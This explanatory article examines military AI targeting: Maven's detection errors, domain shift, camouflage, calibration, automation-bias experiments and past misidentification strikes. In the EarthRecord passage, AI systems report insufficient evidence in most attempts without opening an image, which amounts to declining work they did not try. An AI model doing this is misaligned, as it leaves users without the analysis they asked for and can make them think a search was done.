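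Reports on Maven's first months show that an accuracy figure means little by itself. According to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, the algorithm recognised people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy a week into combat trials. Kraus writes that Maven's detections during its early use in Somalia were wrong more than half the time. Both figures could be right, because a detector can find 80 per cent of the objects present and still make more false detections than correct ones.

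Early on, the algorithms labelled clouds as flying school buses, and in Afghanistan they mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the software assessed each video frame separately, so a box would flicker on and off as the detector found an object in one frame and missed it in the next. Analysts found the flickering so distracting that they soon stopped using the software.

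The same software sometimes outperformed people. During a raid in Somalia, it detected a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed. In another case, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view just before a drone strike. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected him in under a second. These anecdotes come from people who built or used the system, but the shepherd's case illustrates how recognition software could save a civilian.

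An Air Force targeting program was right only about 25 per cent of the time, though it was 90 per cent confident. The 90 per cent was the program's own score, not accuracy measured in an earlier trial. Military Times said the result came from real conditions, but the original Defense One report from December 2021, *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, describes a test. The program had worked well on data from a sensor that viewed a single missile at a slant. The testers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. The 25 per cent therefore measures how one abrupt change of viewpoint affected one program, and is weak evidence about targeting software in general.

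### Changes in terrain, weather and sensors

Engineers use the term "domain shift" for a mismatch between the images a model is trained on and the images it is used on. Maven's developers encountered this problem repeatedly. Models with a 70 per cent success rate in Afghanistan had a 30 per cent success rate in the Philippines, where people stood in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. In Ukraine in 2022, the algorithms failed to recognise tanks, or anything in snow, and detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 per cent.

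US officials collected new satellite images, including pictures of the Russian column on the road to Kyiv, and had companies retrain their algorithms on them. This helped scores begin to recover, although Manson did not tell The Wire China how far. The work also took time, which is scarce in the first days of a war, when a force is likely to be striking fastest. The Maven team kept about two dozen of the more than 1,500 algorithms for Ukraine.

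Even a modest change in the images can make a detector much less reliable. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) tested detectors that look for drones in heat images. On one collection of images, 3 per cent of detections were false when the detector had learned from that collection, and 76 per cent were false when it had learned from another, although the task was the same. In some cases, a camera's automatic contrast adjustment was enough to make the detector lose a drone.

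Sea spray can have the same result. Manson said that US software for recognising Chinese ships from drone boats sometimes lost track of a vessel because of spray, and that its accuracy was still below what anyone would want despite an enormous collection of images. Bateman and Manson (2026), in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, discuss US planners' argument for using such software anyway. The planners argue that in a war, commercial ships would have had time to leave a stretch of ocean, so most of the remaining vessels would be hostile. This relies on a high base rate of hostile targets, which planners could not assume in a city.

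Laboratory scores usually don't account for changes in sensor, terrain, weather or season. Ramirez (2026), in *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition*, reports 98 per cent accuracy at identifying detailed features of targets in a standard set of radar images. That is a good result for familiar images, but it doesn't show how well the model would work with a new sensor over new ground. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) notes that researchers who evaluate drone detectors rarely account for bad weather or the change of seasons. Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, make a similar complaint about a public set of drone pictures of military objects. Published scores are therefore more likely to overstate a detector's performance in the field than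 to understate it.

### Camouflage, decoys and rare weapons

An enemy can deliberately cause a domain shift by camouflaging its vehicles. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) tested this at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*. They trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of uncamouflaged military vehicle, then tested it on real vehicles under foliage, netting or special coverings.

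The detector's score, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 100 and reflects how well it both classified vehicles and located them in the image. It is not the percentage of vehicles recognised. The score fell from 86.6 on uncamouflaged vehicles to 56.8 on camouflaged ones. Foliage lowered the score most because it breaks up a vehicle's outline. The photographs were mostly ground-level close-ups in which a person could still see the vehicle, so the detector's main difficulty was telling one type from another. From the air, camouflage can hide the vehicle altogether. A Ukrainian drone maker told Military Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of targets for this reason.

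Stein and colleagues then used image-generating AI to add artificial camouflage to some of the training pictures. The score on camouflaged vehicles rose to 69.9, recovering a little under half of the loss, and performance on vehicles without camouflage did not fall. The method depends on developers foreseeing what camouflage the enemy will use. The image generators also reproduced foliage and netting better than specialised military coverings, probably because their training data contained few pictures of such coverings.

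A wider problem is the shortage of training images. Nobody can photograph Chinese or Russian missile launchers from every angle, as a car company can photograph pedestrians. A detector may be trained on only a few images of the weapon that matters most, all from similar viewpoints. If it is also trained on few images of the harmless vehicles that look most like that weapon, it has little basis for telling the two apart.

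An inflatable decoy that looks like a tank from above can fool a detector because it has the features the detector learned to label as "tank". Wrecks cause a similar error. In Ukraine, the algorithms could not distinguish working tanks from those with their turrets blown off, so they were useless for judging whether a strike had succeeded.

### What a confidence score is worth

A detector is well calibrated if about 90 per cent of the detections it scores at 0.9 are correct. A detector's scores depend on its training images, and an unfamiliar object can resemble a known class closely enough to score highly. Major General Daniel Simpson, who disclosed the Air Force result, called the program "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

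Bad calibration undermines a detector's main built-in safeguard, the confidence threshold. If wrong detections score around 0.9, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 removes almost none of them. An operator cannot see the problem on the screen, because a well-founded 0.9 looks the same as a baseless one. Testers can find it only by comparing scores with known answers in the conditions where the force will use the software.

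### Newer models that answer questions about images

Vision-language models can discuss a picture in ordinary words, so a user can ask whether a site has changed since 2013. This makes them more flexible than detectors with a fixed list of classes. In November, *EarthRecord* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve recent systems, including versions of OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Claude 5.5, on changes in forests, water, towns and other land cover. Each system received up to four decades of raw satellite data on 56 places, along with tools for writing and running code. An answer counted only if the system got it right in all three attempts.

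The six best systems answered 92.0 per cent of questions correctly when they could calculate the answer from measurements in the data, but only 61.1 per cent when they had to map the change from the images themselves. These were civilian questions about imagery far too coarse to show a painted playground, so the scores don't transfer directly to targeting. Still, mapping change from images is closer to what someone would have had to do to notice that a naval compound now contained a school.

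On one group of questions, three of the systems reported insufficient evidence in 46 to 67 per cent of their attempts, mostly without having opened an image. When they did answer, they were right at least 85 per cent of the time. Declining to answer is safer than guessing, but a hurried reader in a targeting office could see "no change found" and assume that the system had searched the images when it had not.

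The researchers also altered the data from one satellite, though nothing on the ground had changed. Of the answers that had been right, 53.5 per cent changed to wrong ones that matched the false data, although a comparison with other satellites would have exposed the alteration. For the six best systems, a randomly chosen right answer had a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one about 76 to 85 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The scores can therefore help people decide which answers to check first, but they are not reliable enough for deciding which to leave unchecked.

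### What a building looks like and what people use it for

A tank's shape is strong evidence of its purpose, since hardly anyone builds tanks for civilian use. Buildings are more ambiguous. *DOFA-CLIP* (2025) tested a model on eight sets of overhead images and found that it commonly confused playgrounds, stadiums and recreational facilities. Many of its mistakes involved places that people also struggle to tell apart. *RSHallu* (2026), a study of false statements that AI models make about such images, cites a model that described a railway station as industrial land. In *SAMChat*, an off-the-shelf model also described some missile sites without mentioning anything military, although a human expert had identified them as military.

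Better models will probably make fewer of these mistakes. *OmniEarth* (2026) still found weaknesses in fine-grained understanding across 19 vision-language models, but nothing suggests that those weaknesses are permanent. However good the models become, they will still be limited because an image shows a building's form, while its status under the law of war depends mainly on its use. Soldiers can move into a school overnight, or a navy can hand a block to a school, without changing the building's roof or walls.

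A building's use often leaves signs that are visible in images, such as the fence, separate entrance and painted yard at the school in Minab. Software that finds schools could use these signs. But a school may open months before anyone paints the yard, and one whose playground is empty during the holidays may still be in use. Sharper images cannot settle such cases, so somebody has to check other sources, such as the business listings where Reuters found the Minab school.

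The training labels have the same weakness. A picture of a building doesn't come with a label, so a person has to take the label "military" from some other record. *SAMChat* started from a list of missile-site coordinates that satellite-image enthusiasts had compiled, and an expert then checked the images. If a developer had instead taken labels from the US target database, the Minab school would have been labelled a Revolutionary Guard facility, and a model that classified it as military would have been marked correct.

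## Do people catch the mistakes AI makes?

Because detectors mislabel objects, sometimes with high confidence, armed forces rely on people to review the software's output. But reviewers can accept output that is wrong. Psychologists distinguish two forms of this automation bias. People make an error of commission when they act on a system's bad advice, and an error of omission when they do nothing because the system raised no alarm.

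Reviewers can also reject correct output. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2014) named this tendency "algorithm aversion". In their forecasting experiments, people who saw an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it, even when the alternative was a human forecaster who made nearly twice as much error, according to *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*, a guide for forensic scientists. In targeting, aversion can kill civilians, as over-reliance can. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected a correct identification from the ship's combat system before shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

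### Random advice about whom to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, ran a simulated drone mission with 135 students and then with 423 people online. The researchers first showed participants pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike so that they would take the task seriously. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial pictures for 0.65 seconds each, half with a symbol for enemies and half with a symbol for civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants recalled which symbol it had carried and rated their confidence. A robot agreed or disagreed, participants answered again, and then they chose whether to fire a missile.

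The robot agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, the students reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases and the online participants in 67.3 per cent. When it agreed, hardly anyone changed their answer. The students' accuracy fell from 72.1 per cent on their first answers to 53.8 per cent after the robot disagreed. The online group's accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

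These are large effects, but the design made it hard to resist the robot. Participants could not look at the symbol again once it had gone, and they never learned which of their answers were right. Someone who is unsure and believes the robot is better at the task has good reason to switch. The online participants did believe this, rating the robot's ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85, although the robot had told them that it could be wrong. Their mistake was to rate it so highly with no evidence that it could do the task. They also had a clue that it could not, because an adviser that disagrees half the time with someone who does better than chance is probably guessing, though this is hard to notice in 12 rounds.

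The robot's appearance made little difference. Participants changed their minds in 65.1 per cent of disagreements with a machine that gave its opinion in a plain text box, compared with 67.9 per cent for an animated humanoid. They were less willing to reverse a judgment that the people below were civilians than a judgment that they were enemies. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that bad advice to attack may therefore persuade people less often than bad advice to hold fire.

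### Identifying aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by features such as the shape of the tail. They practised on five clear images and then had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. After most answers, they received advice labelled as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Each adviser was described as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

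Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Random advice contradicts a person's first answer about half the time, so if people rarely switched when the adviser agreed with them, they switched in nearly half of the rounds when it disagreed. That rate is closer to Holbrook and colleagues' result than 23 per cent is.

Horowitz and Kahn mainly examined how reliance varied with knowledge of AI and experience of using it. People with the least background in AI switched after AI advice 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among people with a moderate background and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology.

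However, switching was not always an error, since half of the advice was right. Participants also had good reason to take advice, because they were barely better than chance at the task. They correctly identified an average of 2.65 of the five practice aircraft, when guessing would have given 2.5, even though the practice images were clear and had no time limit. Horowitz and Kahn argued that there was no reason to expect military staff to differ from the public at this task, but their later work casts doubt on that.

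In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice aircraft right, compared with 52 per cent for the civilians. In the easier rounds, where a careful look at the picture could settle the answer, the cadets switched to the AI's advice an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time when it was wrong, and the civilians 18.2 per cent. These estimates adjust for practice scores, age, sex, and background and trust in AI. The paper's unadjusted figures of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent look lower because they are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right.

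Kahn and colleagues conclude that military education and exposure to AI can reduce automation bias. This is plausible, but the study cannot separate the effect of training from the effect of who gets into West Point. The civilians also answered in 2022, when far fewer people had used a chatbot. These error rates exclude rounds in which wrong advice confirmed a mistake the participant had already made.

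The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues view this favourably because it shows the cadets responded to evidence of quality. In the experiment, though, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Trusting such a label makes sense only if it is true and applies to the task.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which would make aversion far more common than automation bias. But that figure appears to include rounds in which the advice matched the participant's first answer. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, with AI advice in 44 per cent of them, so there should be about 520 easier rounds with advice. The paper's calculation uses 516, which is nearly all of them. A cadet who keeps a correct answer after the AI agrees with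 it has rejected nothing, so the 45 per cent figure is poor evidence of aversion.

### Soldiers who trusted human analysts more

Better evidence of aversion comes from *Black Box Warfare* (2026), a study by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. They rebuilt the interface of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky (2026) summarizes the results in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*. Participants were more willing to approve a strike based on information from human intelligence officers than on information from the software. The gap was widest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky cautions that this is one study with clear limitations.

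Of all these experiments, this one comes closest to real targeting in both its participants and its software. It undermines the common assumption that soldiers approve whatever a computer recommends. But it only compares how soldiers respond to human and machine advice, without testing whether they respond differently when the advice is wrong. Soldiers who approve fewer of the software's proposals will block some justified strikes as well as some mistaken ones, and they may be no better at telling the two apart.

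Detailed explanations can also help or hurt. According to the abstract posted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), explanations led participants to evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully. That would help if the explanation included something a soldier could check, such as the date of the latest image. But a fluent explanation based on a ten-year-old record might increase approvals just as much.

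*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed more senior officers, at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, in October 2023 about what makes them trust AI in strategic decisions. The survey asked about attitudes, so it does not show how well these officers catch errors.

### Why the results conflict

Some researchers use "algorithm aversion" only when people reject an algorithm that is recognisably better than the alternative, while others use it for any general dislike of algorithms, according to *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*. The Israeli finding is aversion in the looser sense. Soldiers could show such aversion, for example by approving 80 per cent of the strikes that analysts propose and 70 per cent of those that software proposes, and still miss most of the mistakes in both.

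The experiments also differed in what they measured and in how far participants could check the advice.

| Study | Could participants check the advice? | What researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues | Only from memory | Reversals after random disagreement | 58 and 67 per cent |
| Horowitz and Kahn | Partly, since some features were hidden | Any change of answer after advice | 23 per cent |
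| Kahn and colleagues | Yes, in the easier rounds | Changes to a wrong answer after wrong AI advice | 8 per cent of cadets' rounds, 18 per cent of civilians' |
| *Black Box Warfare* | Partly, when they received more detail | Willingness to approve a strike | Lower for software than for human analysts |

The percentages measure different things, so they are not directly comparable. Still, people deferred to the machine most often when they had only a fading memory to check it against, and seldom when they were good at the task and could look again. If that pattern holds in real military staffs, reviewers will catch a mislabelled truck in a clear picture more often than a false entry in a target folder, because nothing in the folder contradicts the entry.

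### What makes people rely on a machine more, or less

Time pressure probably increases reliance, but the aircraft experiments do not isolate its effect. In Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds, people changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often, but they had three seconds less and more of the aircraft was hidden. Horowitz and Kahn consider the effects of difficulty and time limits well established by earlier research. Heavy workload should have a similar effect, since tired reviewers have less attention for each item, but no participant in the aircraft or drone experiments judged more than 12 targets.

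A review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. People stop checking a system that is nearly always right. Better software can still reduce the number of mistakes that get through. Suppose it cuts the mistakes in a list from 20 to 5, while reviewers become complacent and catch 10 per cent of them instead of 50 per cent. An average of 4.5 mistakes would then get through, compared with 10 before. But the remaining mistakes will mostly be plausible, and reviewers will rarely be looking for them.

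Absurd errors probably reduce trust more than plausible ones do. An analyst who has seen Maven label a cloud as a flying school bus has a reason to check the next label. An old record that wrongly calls a school a factory gives the analyst no such reason, because it looks like any other record.

Training seems to help, if it partly explains the difference between cadets and civilians. It is less clear that experience alone does. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites research in which less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow an AI system's recommendation, but also a study in which experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission than inexperienced ones. Years of work with a reliable system may make people either better at judging when to doubt it or convinced that they never need to.

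People's confidence in their own ability also matters. In the nine-country survey, participants who got every practice aircraft wrong later switched after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect score. In the drone experiment with students, those who kept their answer after the robot disagreed had been 66 per cent confident in it on average, while those who changed it had been 49 per cent confident.

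Labels that express confidence in the machine have the opposite effect. Across the whole nine-country sample, describing the AI as extensively tested raised switching by about 1.7 percentage points, a much smaller effect than among the cadets. These descriptions only roughly approximate the numerical scores that detectors produce. A score of 0.9 beside a specific building may well be more persuasive than a general statement about testing.

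The order in which people form a judgment and see the AI's advice may be one of the easiest conditions to change. In both the drone and aircraft experiments, people committed to an answer before they saw the advice. On Maven's map, the software's yellow box can be the first thing an analyst notices about an object. An analyst who has not yet formed a view has nothing to compare with the label, so the experiments may understate how much people would rely on such a display.

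Holbrook and colleagues propose requiring people to deliberate before they see an AI recommendation, or showing it only on request. They cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which such measures reduced overtrust, but they did not test the idea with their drones. A targeting office could have an analyst describe a building from a recent image before opening its record. This would take longer and would help only if the analyst had a recent image.

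### What volunteers in a simulation cannot show

Volunteers in experiments know that nobody will die, so they may take less care than an officer would. They may also take more care than usual because researchers are watching them. Experiments also contain far more mistakes than a real target list should. When half of the advice is wrong, people often have reason to doubt it. A reviewer who has just approved 200 correct entries has almost no reason to doubt the next one, and so may miss it if it is false.

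The experiments provide the least evidence about the error that matters most for Minab. Kahn and colleagues note that their design could not measure errors of omission, because participants always received advice before they could correct an answer. If the accounts are right, staff made this kind of error when they expected Maven to flag stale intelligence and took the absence of a warning as a sign that the record was sound. To test for it, an experimenter would need to plant an outdated record, give no alert and see who checked it.

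Real reviewers also work within an organisation. Unlike volunteers in a study, they can telephone a colleague or ask for another image, but they also have to meet their commanders' deadlines for finding targets. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that if procedures require staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, senior officers are at fault, not the operator's psychology. They suggest studying teams instead of individuals.

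War on the Rocks (2026), a website on defence and strategy, adds that software may filter out options before a commander knows they exist. In the usual account of automation bias, a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the system recommends. If the system has already removed the alternatives, even a very sceptical commander cannot consider them. An experiment that shows each participant one target and one piece of advice cannot detect this problem.

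### How long a review takes

*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes Admiral Cooper's assurance about human decisions and his next sentence, that AI can turn processes that took hours or days "into seconds". Whether that speed leaves time for a serious review depends on which part of the work takes seconds.

Suppose a staff has to review 1,000 targets. At 20 minutes each, the work takes about 333 person-hours. At 20 seconds each, it takes less than six. Journalists reported that some reviews in Gaza took 20 seconds, though others dispute that figure. At 20 minutes per target, a team of ten, the size of Central Command's civilian-harm team before the cuts, would need a little over four eight-hour days. The one person left after the cuts would need about 42 days.

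An analyst with 20 minutes can open a recent image, compare it with the record and search for the site's name, but one with 20 seconds can do little more than confirm that the record exists and that nothing on the screen looks odd. Software that collects the images in advance could make the longer review much quicker without making it worse, as long as analysts still look at the images.

### Why a second look at the same record does little

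More time helps little if the reviewer has nothing new to look at. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 entries are wrong, and that a reviewer with independent information, such as new photographs or local business listings, catches 80 per cent of the mistakes, while one with only the stale record that produced the list catches 10 per cent. The first reviewer leaves 4 mistakes and the second leaves 18. Both sign the same form, so a human signature alone is weak protection.

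Adding more reviewers does not necessarily catch more mistakes. If there were 20 mistakes and ten reviewers each had an independent one-in-ten chance of noticing any given one, about 7 would remain after all ten had finished. But reviewers who read the same record will tend to notice the same two obvious mistakes, and if they do, 18 will remain however many people sign off.

Independent reviewers can also be too suspicious. If the better-informed reviewer wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the 980 correct entries, 49 real military targets come off the list. The commander may need those targets, so the staff have a reason to check doubtful entries further before deleting them.

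Research in medicine suggests that people are bad at judging whether two pieces of information are independent. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave professional radiologists AI predictions, additional information about the case, or both. The additional information improved their performance on average, but the AI predictions did not. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight, a form of aversion, and treated them as if they were statistically independent of what they already knew.

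An officer who reads "Revolutionary Guard facility" in a target folder and then sees the same label on Maven's map could mistake the second label for independent confirmation of the first. If both labels came from one database entry, the officer has learned nothing new from the second.

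## How did mistaken strikes happen before modern AI?

In 1999, the United States mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Reviewers had confirmed the target's location by comparing its coordinates with a database entry, but the two matched because both came from the same faulty work. Official inquiries into this and other strikes before modern AI make it easier to judge what AI adds to the risk.

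### Belgrade: an old address defeats the checks

US intelligence officers wanted to bomb the headquarters of the Yugoslav Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, which supported the war effort. They had its street address but needed its coordinates. In the *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999), CIA director George Tenet told Congress that an officer consulted three maps, none of which marked the directorate or showed where the Chinese embassy now stood. The officer then estimated the position with a land-navigation technique that gives only an approximate location, and mistakenly picked the embassy, about 300 metres from the real headquarters.

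Staff searched several databases for embassies, hospitals and other protected places nearby. China had moved its embassy in 1996, but the databases still placed it about four miles away, so the search found nothing. Satellite pictures showed no flag or seal. CIA staff discussed the target at three meetings without asking how the officer had located it, and the target package included no warning. Reviewers at the US command for Europe and on the Joint Staff in Washington therefore assumed the location was accurate.

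The only automated steps were storing and retrieving records, and nothing suggests that they malfunctioned. Nobody asked the people who knew the embassy's real location. US officials had visited the building, and a 1997 intelligence report gave its address, but nobody had entered the address in the databases. Tenet said that the databases existed to catalogue targets, not places to avoid, and that maintaining them was often the first work to stop when resources ran short.

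One intelligence officer nearly prevented the strike. He had learned of the proposed target by chance and remembered reading that the directorate was a block away. Three days before the bombing, he telephoned the task force in Naples, and that evening he found information that supported his doubts. He did not know that the building was already on the target list, and he left for a training course before he could pass the information on. When he returned on 7 May, he learned that the strike was planned for that night. By the time he reached someone in Naples, the aircraft was on its way. Staff in Europe thought he meant that the building was a different but still legitimate directorate site. The Los Angeles Times (1999) reported that the attack killed three Chinese journalists.

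The CIA reprimanded some of its staff. Tenet praised the officer who had raised doubts (Los Angeles Times, 2000). Intelligence agencies set up faster procedures for critical database updates and agreed to report whenever a foreign embassy moved. Hamre's testimony as deputy defence secretary, *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999* (1999), suggested that target folders should also describe how staff had located a building. Such a description would have exposed the original mistake, but the embassy reporting rule would not protect a school with an outdated record, like the one in Minab.

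### The Vincennes: correct data that the crew misreported

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military and civilian aircraft shared. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people.

The crew probably first mistook the airliner for an F-14 because of a radio signal. According to the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), a crew member selected the airliner on his console to read its identification code. The airliner moved towards the ship, but the zone in which the equipment received replies stayed at the airfield until someone moved it by hand. The equipment apparently picked up a military code from another aircraft on the ground. The crew member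 announced an F-14, and the crew labelled the airliner as one in the ship's Aegis combat system.

Aegis recorded the aircraft climbing past 12,000 feet at about 380 knots. Several crew members remembered it descending at around 7,800 feet, and two recalled a speed of about 445 knots. One crew member repeatedly shouted that it was losing altitude. The captain's air-warfare adviser passed the warnings on without checking the display in front of him, which would have shown it climbing. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which people under stress unconsciously distort new information to fit what they expect.

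Another officer called out that the aircraft might be a commercial airliner, and the captain acknowledged him by raising a hand. But the captain had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, and he spent most of that time watching the gunboats. The large screens he relied on did not show altitude. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had used only the data from the ship's system.

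In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) says that Aegis mislabelled the airliner as a fighter and calls automation bias a primary cause. The investigation does not support this, because the crew assigned the label. The crew did not reject a correct identification by Aegis either, although Kahn and colleagues suggest they did. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that Aegis had never been advertised as able to identify types of aircraft. Aegis did have the airliner's correct altitude and identification code, but people overlooked both. Still, seeing "F-14" on a screen may have made one person's guess seem like an established fact.

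Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens, a listening zone that follows the selected aircraft, and exercises in which some targets behave like airliners. He did not recommend disciplining anyone, and the defence secretary withdrew the only letter of censure, which a senior commander had issued.

### Patriot: crews trained to trust the computer

The US Army's Patriot system shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its radar tracks an object, and its computer classifies the object by flight path and other characteristics, including whether it responds to an electronic request to identify itself. An operator must authorise each shot in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

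*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s defence against nuclear missiles. Safeguard was meant to fight at the edge of space in a nuclear war, when commanders would accept a high risk of mistakes. Patriot operates in lower, more crowded airspace. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, writes that the Army at first advised against using automatic mode. But crews needed it against Iraqi ballistic missiles in 1991, because people could not manage such fast engagements by hand, and apparent success made the Army overconfident. Hawley described the dangers in an unpublished 1992 paper. The Army later reduced its crews' training and experience.

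During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missiles destroyed two friendly aircraft and killed three aircrew. The first was a British Tornado returning to base in Kuwait on 22 March. As it descended, the Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) found that the computer's criteria covered missiles worldwide and were far too broad for the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's identification equipment had also failed, probably without warning its crew. The Patriot battery had not loaded a second set of identification codes, and its own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

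The Patriot crew fired in self-defence, within their rules. The Ministry of Defence estimated that they had about a minute to decide, while *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the Army had taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system "without question".

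Commanders responded by keeping launchers on standby so that someone could check again before firing. This safeguard contributed to the next accident. In April, radar interference created a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, but the batteries were still in automatic mode and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor shot down a US Navy F/A-18. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for a missile. All three may have been responding to the same false track.

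Patriot's record looks very different depending on whether one counts engagements or flights. US crews fired in 11 engagements, nine against real missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so the precision was 82 per cent. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted 41,000 coalition flights during the campaign. The two mistakes amount to about 0.005 per cent of those flights, although many of the flights may never have come near a battery. The two figures differ so much because there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

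Earlier tests of the Patriot missile system had revealed misclassifications, but crews' training did not cover them. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) quotes an Army briefing from that year, which acknowledged that Patriot had identified too few aircraft in past exercises and recommended operating it manually. Hawley blames the organisation more than the operators, who did what the Army had trained them to do.

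After the second accident, the Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control, and the Army changed the software, added oversight and taught crews to question classifications. But similar mistakes continued in later software tests. In 2017, Hawley wrote that training was still too short and that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

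### Kunduz and Kabul: mistakes by people watching from the air

On 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship attacked a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing at least 42 people. The crew mistook the hospital for a building the Taliban had seized. Afghan forces had supplied the correct coordinates of that building, but the aircraft was so far away that its targeting system pointed to an open field, according to the investigation report quoted by Texas Public Radio (2016). The crew then looked for a building that matched a description given over the radio and chose the hospital.

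Before the Kunduz airstrike, a crew member operating a video sensor warned that the crew might have the wrong building. The crew asked the ground team, who took 15 seconds to confirm that the large complex was the right one, according to *Aircrew Had Doubts in Kunduz Airstrike; Ground Team Said 'Engage'* (2016). The ground team's description had caused the crew's mistake about what they were looking at, so repeating it could not correct the mistake.

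The Kunduz hospital was on the no-strike list, but the gunship that attacked it had taken off 69 minutes early, without adequate preparation, and lost a critical communications system on the way, according to *'Fog of War' Led to Deadly Kunduz Hospital Strike* (2016). Headquarters had the list and received the target's coordinates a minute before the attack, but nobody noticed that they matched the hospital's. The gunship fired for 29 minutes. After hospital staff got through to headquarters, officers there took 17 minutes to realise the mistake, and by then the gunship had stopped firing, The Washington Times (2015) reported. The command suspended several of those involved and began disciplinary proceedings.

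In August 2021, a US drone in Kabul struck a car that the military believed was carrying a bomb for the Islamic State group. The strike killed ten civilians, including seven children. Crootof attributes both the Kabul and Kunduz strikes to confirmation bias, the tendency to read ambiguous information as support for what one already believes. This fits Kabul better than Kunduz, where the crew voiced doubts and received a wrong answer. In Kabul, the most useful safeguard might have been someone assigned to look for an innocent explanation. A year after the strike, the Pentagon published a plan to reduce civilian harm.

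### Would more automation have helped?

| Case | Kind of error | Role of automation | Missed chance to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | Record error | Databases returned the embassy's old address | Ask people who knew the embassy |
| Vincennes | Inference error | Aegis tracked the airliner correctly but displayed the crew's label | Check the altitude |
| Patriot, Tornado | Recognition error | Computer classified the aircraft as a missile | Wait for its path to change |
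| Patriot, F/A-18 | Recognition error | System tracked a false missile and fired automatically | Keep launchers on standby |
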